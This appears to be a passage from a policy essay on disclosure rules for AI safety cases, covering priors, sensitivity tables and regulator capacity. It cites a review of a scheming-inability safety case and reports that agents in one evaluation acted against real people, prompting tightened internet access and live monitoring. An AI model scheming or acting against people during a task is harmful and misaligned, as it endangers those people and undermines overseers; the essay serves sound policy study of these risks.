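*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that two members of the review team used formal measures of how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". The likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

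I think they're right that an output such as a lone "95%" is falsely precise, and that this counts in favour of disclosure. A developer can avoid false precision by giving a sensitivity table that runs from 68% to 95%, or by stating that the claim holds only if an old attempt is worth at least 0.374 of a new one. If even that is too exact, the developer can use broad bands that each cover a factor of ten.

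More worryingly, developers may respond by dropping the numbers, which the EU Code allows. Bayesian methods aren't yet the default in AI evaluation anyway. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics tool for such evaluations, says the tool's designers held back from Bayesian methods partly because priors are complex for users to set up.

A claim made in words can also rest on a prior. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an updated model whose two predecessors have been in safe use for over a year. The new model does at least as well as they did on their safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is also safe. The developer is borrowing the predecessors' safety record at close to full weight, without applying a discount or listing exclusions.

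A disclosure rule should therefore apply to any safety claim that relies on earlier evidence, whatever the claim's format. A developer that writes "low risk" can still list its sources and exclusions, though it can't give an ESS or a sensitivity table. Murray and colleagues point out that people can later check whether a numerical prediction was wrong, which is harder with a word like "significantly". A regulator that wants numbers will probably have to ask for them, at least for the few claims that determine whether a model goes on sale.

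### Secrecy and staff

Developers can fairly object that some details would help attackers, including the testers' techniques and even the breach rate. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, an attacker who uses an automated tool to make a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But the developer could give the logs and techniques to the reviewer alone, and publish the prior, its weight and the sensitivity table.

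A harder objection to answer is that nobody reviewing AI is in FDA's position. FDA checks applicants' calculations itself and can hold up a product until it's satisfied. AISI has expert testers and early access to some models, but its capacity is limited. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test acted against real people, and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

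A few people can check the calculations, but if the developer hadn't listed the contractor's report, only someone with the right to look through the company's records could have found it.
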